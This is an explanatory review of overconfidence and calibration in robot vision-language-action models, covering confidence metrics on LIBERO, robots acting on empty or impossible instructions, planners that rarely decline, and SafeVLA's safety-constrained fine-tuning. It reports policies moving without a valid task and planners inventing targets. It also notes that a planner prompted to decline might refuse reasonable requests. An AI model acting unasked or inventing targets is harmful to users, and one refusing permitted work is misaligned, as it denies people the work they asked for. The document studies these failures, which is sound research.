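# Reducing overconfidence in robot action models through safety-constrained fine-tuning or RLHF, and the effect on task success

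## What overconfidence means for a robot action model

A robot action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Researchers also call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Earlier robots mostly ran separate, hand-built programs for perception and control, which worked well enough on factory floors but poorly elsewhere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, trace the newer approach to language models, which researchers first extended to handle images and then trained to generate actions.

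A robot action model can continue smoothly through a task after it has gone wrong. For example, the gripper may close on nothing, rise, move to the basket and open, much as it would in a successful attempt. People call this overconfidence, but they also use the word for several other problems. One proposed remedy is further training, either under a safety constraint or on human judgements of which behaviour is better. Whether this helps, and how much it reduces task success, depends a good deal on which problem one measures.

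### How the models produce motion

A robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. Here, the policy is the model. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure. At each step, the policy receives the current image and the instruction and outputs an action, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats.

OpenVLA, the seven-billion-parameter model that *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced, represents an action as a short sequence of tokens, the units a language model normally uses for text. Vision encoders turn the image into numerical features, a small network converts those into the input format of the language model Llama 2, and Llama 2 outputs the action tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers, which specify a small change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and the state of its gripper. For each number, OpenVLA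 divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, each with its own token. The model computes a probability for each bin and the robot executes the most probable one, so probabilities are available for every action without extra computation.

The π0 model from the company Physical Intelligence has no such menu of bins. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, generate motion by flow matching, a technique related to the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, they mix a demonstrated sequence of actions $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstrated actions. At run time the model starts from pure noise ($\tau = 0$) and follows its own predicted direction $v_\theta$ in ten steps of size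 $\delta = 0.1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $o$ is the observation. The result is a chunk of 50 future actions in continuous numbers, which suits fast and delicate work such as folding laundry.

A flow model defines a probability density over motions, but that density is hard to compute. The exact calculation involves determinants that *CrossVLA* (2026) describes as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation, and according to *πRL* (2025) it is inaccurate when the model takes few denoising steps. Even an exact density would not be limited to values between 0 and 1. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore rules out applying token-based confidence estimators directly to flow-matching models.

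Models with similar names can output actions in different forms. π0-FAST, unlike the related π0, outputs tokens, so Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) could use its action probabilities but not π0's in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of tokens.

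### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrated actions, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely. For OpenVLA, this means raising the probability of the demonstrator's token at every step, and the objective doesn't account for whether the attempt succeeded. In preparing its simulated training data, the OpenVLA team also replayed all 2,000 demonstrations and discarded the 307 that failed, so the model had no failures to learn from.

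Reinforcement learning has the policy attempt the task and scores the outcome with a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. The safety-constrained version also scores unsafe events and keeps their expected total below a set limit.

In preference training, a person or program judges which of two outputs or rollouts is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgements and reinforcement learning updates the model. Direct preference optimisation skips the reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it needs the probability of each action chunk under both the current model and its starting version. These probabilities are hard to compute for flow models, so *CrossVLA* uses the flow model's prediction error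 instead.

### LIBERO and what it counts as success

Most of the measurements on robot action models come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built its 130 tasks to study whether robots forget old skills while learning new ones. Later researchers mostly use 40 of them as a general test of manipulation, in four suites of ten:

- Spatial, with the same objects in different layouts
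- Object, with different objects to pick up
- Goal, with the same scene and different instructions
- Long, also called LIBERO-10, with tasks that take several stages

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. A typical evaluation runs each task from 50 starting arrangements, which makes 500 rollouts per suite.

A rollout succeeds when the scene meets a list of conditions, such as the soup being in the basket or the drawer being open. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes how the simulator's checker runs after every control step and ends the rollout as a success once all the conditions hold. A rollout that uses up its allotted steps first is a failure. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives limits of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite, for LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of the benchmark. The task success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. This definition matters for safety because a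 robot that knocks over a bottle on its way to the basket still succeeds if the listed conditions hold at the end, and a robot that correctly stops and waits for help scores the same as one that continues and fails.

LIBERO has also become easy. Fine-tuned OpenVLA averaged 76.5% across the four suites in 2024, whereas *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) lists 94.1% for π0 and 96.9% for its successor π0.5. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% for a model that scored 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera position and lighting. LIBERO scores are high partly because the test barely differs from the training data. The test tasks keep the instructions, objects and goals of the training tasks and change only the starting positions slightly (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *LIBERO-PRO*, 2025). In the Object suite, *ManipScope* (2026) measured a shift of at most 1.9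 cm in the object that the robot must move. Such high success rates make confidence hard to study, because at 99% success, 500 rollouts contain only about five failures, too few to establish whether confidence drops when it should.

### From token probabilities to a confidence

Confidence, in the sense that calibration research uses, is a number from 0 to 1 that one reads as the estimated probability that the attempt will succeed. OpenVLA does not output such a number, so somebody has to construct it. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this for token-based models by averaging the probabilities of the tokens that the model selects:

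$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k \; p^{(d)}_{t,k}$$

Here $D$ is the number of action dimensions (seven for OpenVLA) and $p^{(d)}_{t,k}$ is the probability the model assigns to bin $k$ of dimension $d$ at time $t$. If the most probable bins in the seven dimensions have probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 and 1.00, the action-token confidence is 0.90. Zollo and Zemel mostly measure it at the first step, before the robot has moved, because a warning is most useful then.

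Token probabilities are a slightly odd proxy for the chance of success, because the model is trained to predict the demonstrator's next movement, while success depends on the whole rollout. Zollo and Zemel hypothesize, and set out to test, that the two are linked because a model tends to give high probability to its actions in familiar situations, where it also tends to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a reason to doubt this link. If demonstrators idly opened and closed an empty gripper while moving the arm, a model that imitates them well will split its probability between "open" and "close", and its confidence will drop even though the choice doesn't affect the task. Conversely, Zollo and Zemel note that the model may still assign high probability to its next movement after a bottle has fallen out of reach, when the chance of success is close to zero.

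### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

A confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the observed frequency of success. Writing $C$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), perfect calibration means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

so that among all the attempts with confidence 0.8, the robot completes 80%. Overconfidence is the case where the confidence is higher than the success frequency.

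The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the rollouts by confidence, divides them into $M$ groups, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages these differences with weights for group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Because ECE takes absolute values, underconfidence and overconfidence both raise it, so a high ECE alone does not show that a model is overconfident. ECE is also noisy at the scale of these experiments. Zollo and Zemel split 500 rollouts into 12 groups of about 42. The success rate of a group that size has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error.

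The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. It splits into two parts. With $\eta(C)$ for the true success rate among attempts that share the confidence $C$,

$$E[(C-Y)^2] = E[(C-\eta(C))^2] + E[\eta(C)(1-\eta(C))]$$

The term $E[(C-\eta(C))^2]$ is the squared calibration error. The remaining term is small when the confidence sorts attempts into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and large when every group contains a mix of successes and failures. A confidence that sorts attempts well has good discrimination. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting.

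Suppose a robot reports 0.9 confidence on each of 100 attempts and succeeds in 60. Its confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.30. The 60 successes each contribute $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier score and the 40 failures each contribute $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for an average of 0.33. The decomposition gives the same total, with $0.3^2 = 0.09$ from calibration error and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ from the mix of successes and failures. If the robot instead reports 0.6 every time, calibration is perfect and the Brier score falls to 0.24. An operator still can't tell which attempts to interrupt, because every attempt has the same confidence.

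Now suppose the confidence takes one value on half of the attempts and another value on the rest, with 45 successes in the first half and 15 in the second. The four rows of the table compare the possibilities for the same 60 successes and 40 failures.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every attempt | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on every attempt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
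| 0.9 on the half with 45 successes, 0.3 on the half with 15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 on the same two halves | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The bottom row is badly overconfident but still useful. An operator could set an alarm at 0.97 and catch 35 of the 40 failures, although the alarm would also interrupt 15 successes.

### Three problems under one name

An inflated success estimate is the problem that these metrics capture: the robot reports 0.9 and succeeds 60% of the time.

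A separate problem is an over-concentrated action distribution, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one movement even when several would be reasonable or the demonstrations disagree. For token-based models, researchers can measure this with entropy, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes for each action token as $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. It is zero when one bin has all the probability and about 5.5 when 256 bins share it equally. For flow models, researchers can draw several motions from the same observation and measure their spread, or use a signal that takes less compute, such as the one *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) derives from the path between noise and action. Low entropy is not necessarily a fault, since sometimes only one grasp will work. Because OpenVLA executes the most probable token, training could flatten its distribution considerably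 without changing its movements, as long as the same token remains the most probable.

An overconfident robot may also go ahead when it should stop. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, and the policy still reached for the spot where the bottle normally stands and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it made almost the same movement as before. These tests observed only behaviour, so they don't show whether the token probabilities fell when the bottle disappeared. Even if they did, the fall would have had no effect unless some part of the system acted on it. A robot with perfectly calibrated confidence can estimate a 10% chance of success and still carry on. To stop, it needs a confidence threshold and an alternative action, such as asking a person. The right threshold depends on how bad a failure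 is compared with an interruption.

A training method can therefore improve one of these without changing the others. For example, a safety constraint might teach a robot to avoid a glass without making any reported probability more accurate.

An inflated success estimate is the easiest of the three to quantify, but the gap between confidence and success can shrink for different reasons. If the robot reports 0.9 and completes 60 of 100 tasks, the gap closes if training raises its successes to 90 and leaves its confidence unchanged. It also closes if the robot still completes 60 tasks and its confidence falls to 0.6, which simply rescaling the reported number could achieve without training the policy, or if its confidence falls to 0.5 while it gets worse and completes only 50. ECE is zero in all three cases. The Brier score separates them (0.09, 0.24 and 0.25), but mostly because it moves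 with the success rate, so a lower score after training may mean only that the robot fails less often. AUROC can also mislead. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) raised it from 0.45 to 0.73 while average task success fell from 58% to 55%.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that the confidence with the best expected Brier score at any moment of a rollout is the policy's value function, which here is the probability of success given the rollout so far and the same policy staying in control. Training that changes the policy's actions also changes this probability, so a confidence that was accurate for the old policy may be wrong for the new one.

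## How confident robot models are after training on demonstrations

Training on demonstrations teaches a robot action model to assign probabilities to its next movement, but not to estimate its chance of success. When researchers treat those probabilities as confidence, they find that overconfidence varies with the model, the task and the stage of the attempt. Calibration error is already low in some settings, so further training that simply lowers confidence would make some models worse calibrated.

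### What the imitation loss measures

For a token-based model such as OpenVLA, supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the demonstrated actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p^{(d)}_{t}\bigl(a^{*}_{t,d}\bigr)$$

where $a^{*}_{t,d}$ is the bin that contains the demonstrator's action in dimension $d$ at time $t$. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often demonstrators choose each movement in that situation. At best, then, a probability of 0.9 means that about nine in ten demonstrators would move this way, which is a different claim from nine in ten attempts succeeding.

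Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a task with two steps and two actions, $a$ and $a'$, to show that a model's confidence in an action can differ greatly from its chance of success. In the first state, $a'$ earns a reward of 1 and $a$ earns nothing. In the second state, neither action earns anything. An attempt succeeds if the total reward is at least 1, so only the first choice matters. An optimal demonstrator always picks $a'$ in the first state and can pick either action with equal probability in the second. A model that copies this demonstrator perfectly always succeeds, but it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the action it chooses in the second state.

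The model has imitated the demonstrator correctly here, since 0.5 is the best possible prediction of the demonstrator's action, but that value is half the true probability of success. The confidence at the first step is 1, which is the right answer only because the decisive choice happens to come first. If the coin flip came first, the first-step confidence would be 0.5. This is part of why Francis-Meretzki and colleagues object to judging a whole rollout by the confidence in its first action.

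The gap produces underconfidence in this example, but it can also produce overconfidence. Suppose demonstrators always lift a slippery bottle by the neck, and this grasp works about 60% of the time. A model trained on their recordings will learn to give the grasp a probability close to 1. Adding the failed recordings back into the training data wouldn't help, because the demonstrators used the same grasp in those too. The training signal would also have to include which attempts succeeded.

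As with OpenVLA, the training data usually leave out failures. *VLAConf*, for example, describes a workflow that uses only successful demonstrations. After a missed grasp, the robot can therefore see a scene unlike any in those demonstrations, and the training loss doesn't directly constrain the model's probabilities in that scene. They may fall because the scene is unfamiliar, a link Zollo and Zemel set out to test, or they may stay high.

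### Confidence before the robot moves

Zollo and Zemel tested four token-based action models, each fine-tuned on the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA and MolmoAct produce separate tokens for each dimension of the movement. UniVLA produces four tokens from a vocabulary of 16 codes, and a decoder turns them jointly into a movement. NORA compresses a chunk of several actions into tokens that mix all the dimensions. Zollo and Zemel also ran OpenVLA on three suites with its weights reduced to 8 and 4 bits, which brings the total to 22 combinations of model and suite. Each combination had 500 attempts, and the main results measure confidence as the average token probability before the first action.

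The table gives the success rate and ECE for the 16 full-precision combinations.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8%, ECE 0.088 | 88.0%, ECE 0.060 | 75.8%, ECE 0.151 | 53.2%, ECE 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86.0%, ECE 0.113 | 93.6%, ECE 0.046 | 84.6%, ECE 0.129 | 77.2%, ECE 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97.2%, ECE 0.162 | 96.2%, ECE 0.082 | 95.8%, ECE 0.116 | 93.2%, ECE 0.134 |
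| NORA | 89.4%, ECE 0.099 | 96.0%, ECE 0.210 | 88.0%, ECE 0.065 | 67.4%, ECE 0.184 |

Across the four suites, OpenVLA and MolmoAct always have higher calibration error where their success rate is lower. The worst case is OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where it completed 53% of the tasks. If its calibration error there is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.91. The lower-precision versions of OpenVLA gave broadly similar results to the original.

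UniVLA and NORA don't follow this pattern. Each has its highest ECE on the suite where it succeeds most often, and most of that error must be underconfidence. NORA failed on 4% of its Object attempts, and since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210. By the same reasoning, at least 0.134 of UniVLA's ECE of 0.162 on Spatial is underconfidence. Training that lowered these models' confidence would increase the error.

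Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from what the tokens represent. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the cross-entropy loss acts directly on the tokens for each movement dimension. UniVLA and NORA use latent or compressed tokens and additional training objectives, which may weaken the relationship between token probability and success. This explanation is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways, and the study did not vary token design alone.

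These results bear on whether training needs to change at all. According to Zollo and Zemel, image-classification researchers first believed that higher accuracy came with poorer calibration, so they added calibration terms to the training loss. Later work found that more accurate networks were generally better calibrated and that simple corrections after training were often enough. OpenVLA and MolmoAct fit this later finding, at least across these suites, but UniVLA and NORA show that high task success does not guarantee good calibration.

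Some of the apparent calibration also depends on how one combines the token probabilities. Using the highest probability instead of the average reduces UniVLA's mean ECE over the four suites from 0.123 to 0.049. The same change raises OpenVLA's from 0.170 to 0.251, which is almost exactly its average failure rate. One would expect this match if the highest token probability were close to 1 on nearly every attempt. UniVLA succeeds about 96% of the time, so near-certainty on every attempt looks accurate for it.

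### How much the first reading reveals about individual attempts

A confidence estimate can have a low ECE without helping to identify failures. *VLAConf* tested one on the flow-matching model π0.5 that was just the success rate from an earlier set of attempts and used no information about the current attempt. Its ECE was 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

Zollo and Zemel's figures allow a similar comparison. A constant confidence equal to the success rate $s$ has a Brier score of $s(1-s)$. For OpenVLA on Object, that is $0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.106$, slightly better than the 0.108 for the model's own confidence. On LIBERO-10, the constant would score 0.249 against the model's 0.398. Repeating the calculation for all 22 combinations gives the constant the lower Brier score every time. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody knows the success rate before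 running the tests, but it still shows that little is lost by ignoring the first-step confidence.

Zollo and Zemel ran a related check that avoids this advantage. They replaced each attempt's confidence with the model's average confidence for that suite, which removes variation between attempts but keeps any general overconfidence. The Brier score generally changed little, so differences in confidence between attempts before the robot moves seem to carry little information about which will fail.

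Averaging confidence over the movement dimensions also hides some variation. Zollo and Zemel tested OpenVLA and MolmoAct on the Spatial and Goal suites, treating the highest token probability in each dimension as a separate confidence. ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. One possible reason is that nearly every training demonstration contains gripper commands, while large wrist rotations are much less common. Correcting each dimension separately with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from confidence to success, worked better than applying one correction to the average.

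### Confidence during the attempt

More information becomes available once the robot starts moving. Zollo and Zemel measured confidence at 100 points through each rollout for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. In all six settings, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, when confidence also tended to differ most between successful and failed attempts. After that, calibration either levelled off or worsened towards its starting level. UniVLA showed a similar rise and decline. The late decline fits the earlier example of the bottle out of reach, where the model can still assign high confidence to its next movement after the attempt has failed.

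In a second measurement, calibration also improved over the first half of execution. *VLAConf* tested OpenVLA-OFT with a discrete action head and found that the ECE of the model's action-token confidence, averaged over the same three suites, fell from 0.212 before execution to 0.092 at the halfway point.

The halfway point is harder to use on a running robot than these results suggest, because nobody knows how long an attempt will last until it ends. Measuring confidence there may also make it look better at separating successes from failures than it is. Successful rollouts end as soon as the task is complete, while failures usually continue to the step limit, so the halfway point typically comes after more steps in a failure than in a success. Some of the difference in confidence could come from comparing different stages of the task.

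Averaging all the confidences so far, instead of using only the current one, improved the Brier score throughout the rollout but generally worsened ECE. Near the end, almost all the attempts with the lowest average confidence failed, even though that average was still high. An operator could therefore use the average to compare attempts, but it would badly overstate the chance that those attempts would succeed. But the ranking isn't reliable everywhere. When Godwin took a similar running average at fixed steps on LIBERO-10, using the least confident dimension, the ranking from unmodified OpenVLA was near chance.

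Zollo and Zemel suggest using confidence to decide when to stop a robot, and they illustrate this with the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task while the gripper was near or touching an object. In one rollout, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have stopped it before contact. In another, confidence started below the threshold but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In a different successful rollout, confidence dipped below the threshold during the grasp, so the rule would have raised a false alarm. The examples are hand-picked, and nobody tested the rule as a working monitor.

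Zollo and Zemel took all their measurements on simulated LIBERO tasks close to the models' training data. They estimate that an equivalent study on physical robots would take thousands of executions. They give no baseline figure for flow-matching models such as π0. Sensor noise, delays, hardware faults and unfamiliar objects could change the results, and Zollo and Zemel warn against treating low error in one setting as a general guarantee.

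### Action models that start without a valid instruction

A robot can also act when it should stay still, and this can be measured without probabilities. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six action models fine-tuned on LIBERO. They used the Goal suite, which has ten tasks in one kitchen scene, and changed only the instruction, keeping the starting arrangement and random seeds fixed. They ran 200 attempts per condition. They counted the robot as not having started only if it completed nothing, touched nothing and kept its hand within 5 cm of the starting position.

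When the instruction was empty, all six models started moving in every attempt. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% (Fast-WAM) to 94.0% (π0.5) of attempts. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 attempts. The models tended to repeat certain tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate, and the most common task differed between models in the same scene.

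The usual LIBERO score would not capture most of this because it measures only whether the robot completes the task assigned to each starting arrangement. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed that task in 9% of attempts, and someone looking only at that number might conclude that the robot mostly did nothing.

Jang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training data. Every example pairs an instruction with a demonstrated action, and each demonstration ends when the task is complete. Some developers also remove the steps in which the robot stands still. The data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to wait.

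The instruction strongly affected which task the robot attempted. When Jang and colleagues gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of attempts. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", both versions still started every time, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of attempts.

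These experiments show more directly that the models lack the option of not acting than that they overestimate their chance of success. An empty instruction assigns no task, so there is no success probability to misjudge. Jang and colleagues did not test whether the models' internal signals reflected the problem, and they ran all the experiments in one simulated kitchen.

The paper then tested three ways to prevent the unwanted starts. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the models, and it reduced SmolVLA's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. A separate check compared the model's first planned movements with and without the instruction and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked well for five models, but for π0.5 it let the arm move on some meaningless instructions and blocked many valid ones, which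 cut success from 96.0% to 73.5%.

In the remaining approach, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on ordinary demonstrations, but in about 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty, neutral or random one and set the target action to holding still. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The resulting models never completed a task in 1,800 attempts where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", while a comparison model trained without the altered samples did so in 60.5% to 63.0% of attempts. On valid instructions, the models succeeded in 91.5% to 95.0% of attempts, against 92.5% for the comparison model, so the altered samples did not clearly reduce task success.

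The training had a narrower effect than these numbers suggest. The arm often drifted slowly, and depending on the instruction, it stayed within 5 cm in anywhere from 87.5–100% of attempts with one seed to 1–57% with another. More importantly, the training did not carry over to sensible-looking requests for objects that weren't there. When asked, for example, to pick up a missing banana or open a missing refrigerator, the models always started, and they completed an unrelated task in 66% to 70% of attempts. They had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like tasks, but not tasks that can't be done, which are much harder to recognise.

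### Planners that rarely decline

Some robots use a separate planner above the action model. The planner is a vision-language model that reads an image and an instruction and writes a plan in words, which another system turns into movement. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark that tests whether planners decline instructions they should not carry out. The benchmark does not measure the confidence or behaviour of action models.

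The benchmark has 6,069 pairs of images and instructions, drawn from 1,250 images in five robotics datasets. The instructions fall into eight categories, including requests for missing objects, references that fit several objects, physically impossible actions and contradictory demands. A vision-language model described the objects in each image, and fixed rules and templates then produced the instructions, so mistakes in the descriptions can lead to wrong labels. Another language model classified each answer as declining or acting, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a 200-answer sample.

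Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often, at 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a planner made for robots, declined 16.5% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 27B declined 9.2%. On average, the planners declined 41.3% of requests for missing objects but only 2.6% of ambiguous ones, such as a request to move "the wooden block" when the scene contains several. Whether planners should decline ambiguous requests is somewhat debatable, since picking any block would be fine in many homes. In a breakdown of GPT 5.4's failures, 430 involved an invented target, which is harder to excuse. Within the GPT 5.4 family, larger models were not noticeably better, and more reasoning made the models decline less often.

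Prompting helped the planner, Gemini Robotics ER, far more than it helped the action models. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, explicitly telling it that it could decline raised the rate at which it did so from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding examples raised it to 93.6%. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for declining, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore don't show how many reasonable instructions the planner would now refuse, and refusing those would lower task success.

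A better planner could stop some bad commands before they reach the action model. But if the planner picks the wrong block and passes on a clear instruction to move it, the action model receives an ordinary task. The action model's confidence could be high, and even well calibrated for moving that block, while the robot moves a block the user didn't want moved.

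## Safety-constrained fine-tuning and its effect on task success

Safety-constrained fine-tuning lets a robot action model learn from its own attempts, including the collisions and failures that demonstration data leave out. In simulation, training with a limit on unsafe events has sharply reduced those events, with little or no loss of task success compared with training on reward alone. Fewer unsafe events do not necessarily mean that the model's confidence is more accurate. The training objective does not include confidence, and the published tests mainly measure collisions and completed tasks.

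### The constrained objective

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the robot takes an action and receives a task reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, training tries to solve

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) = E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le b$$

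where $b$ is the limit and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later events less weight. Several kinds of cost can each have their own limit. (Safety can also enter through preferences between attempts, as in GRAPE, instead of through a limit.)

Neural networks are hard to train under a strict limit, so most methods turn the limit into an adjustable price, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\theta}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta) - b\bigr)$$

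Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by two routes. The short route passes a shelf of glasses, succeeds 90% of the time and causes four unsafe events on average. The long route causes none but succeeds only 60% of the time, because the robot often runs out of steps. If the limit is an average of two unsafe events per attempt, the best policy takes the short route half the time, which meets the limit and succeeds 75% of the time.

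The two routes score equally at a multiplier of 0.075, because the short route raises success by 0.30 but adds four unsafe events. A lower multiplier trains the robot to take the short route every time, and a higher one trains it to take the long route. If the limit is tightened to one unsafe event, the robot can take the short route only a quarter of the time, which lowers success to 67.5%.

The safety constraint reduces task success in this example because the risky route is the better way to finish the task. The trade-off can disappear when the same mistakes cause both unsafe events and failures, as when a robot gets stuck in a corner and keeps hitting the wall.

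### One round of training

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves the constrained problem with a modified version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model attempts a batch of tasks in simulation, and the simulator records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The algorithm estimates two advantages for each action. The reward advantage $A^r$ is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that point, and the cost advantage $A^c$ is the same comparison for cost.
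3. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make actions with a high value of $(A^r - \lambda A^c)/(1+\lambda)$ more probable. A clip removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than about 10% in one round.
4. The multiplier moves by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(J_C - b))$, so it rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

SafeVLA starts with a cost weight of $\lambda = 0.001$ and updates it with a step size of $\alpha = 0.035$. For its navigation task, the limit on average unsafe events is about 2.3. If the first batch averages 12.3, $\lambda$ rises by 0.35 to 0.351. For an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, the combined advantage, before the division, then falls from 0.998 to 0.298. After two more batches with the same average cost, it is about −1.1, and because it is negative, training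 makes the action less probable.

In SafeVLA's navigation training, the average cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of the 15 million steps. The success rate rose quickly over the same period and more slowly afterwards.

### SafeVLA's tasks, costs and results

SafeVLA trains a simulated mobile robot with an arm to find objects in a home, pick them up, or do both in sequence. The starting model, SPOC, learned from simulated demonstrations and chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as moving forward 20 cm or ending the attempt.

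A safety cost can only teach the robot about hazards it meets during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and looked for five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- knocking over fragile items next to the target
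- dislodging something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Training in simple one-room scenes without these hazards resulted in a navigation cost of 5.01 instead of 1.85, and a success rate of 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

Each step that breaks a safety rule adds 1 to the cost, but a violation that unfolds over several steps adds 1 only at the last step. Severity doesn't affect the cost, so brushing a wall adds as much as knocking down a knife. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that remained after training on reward alone, which still allows more than two violations per navigation attempt.

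The fairest test of the constraint's effect on success is a comparison with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model with reinforcement learning on task reward alone. A variant, FLaRe-RS, subtracts safety costs directly from the reward. The table gives the success rate and the average safety cost per attempt.

| Training | Find object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (SPOC) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
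| Reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Reward minus penalty (FLaRe-RS) | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Constrained (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks is 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3.85% improvement in success, which is relative and equals about 3 percentage points. With 171 to 200 test attempts per task, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that the constraint did not noticeably reduce success, but they are weak evidence that the constraint increased it.

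Safety training can lower task success. FLaRe-RS's average success rate was about 7 points below FLaRe's, mostly because of the fetch task. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties within their own method, and none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier. Success also depended on how the multiplier was updated. Two alternative update rules gave pick-up success rates of 86.2% and 92.8%, a wider gap than the one between SafeVLA and FLaRe.

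The constraint may have done so little harm to task success partly because unsafe behaviour and failure often went together. The correlation between an attempt's safety cost and its success was −0.39 under FLaRe and −0.18 (p = 0.014) under SafeVLA. The SafeVLA correlation misses Zhang and colleagues' 1% significance threshold, so they conclude that safety became largely decoupled from success. It would pass the more common 5% threshold, though, so the link looks weaker rather than absent.

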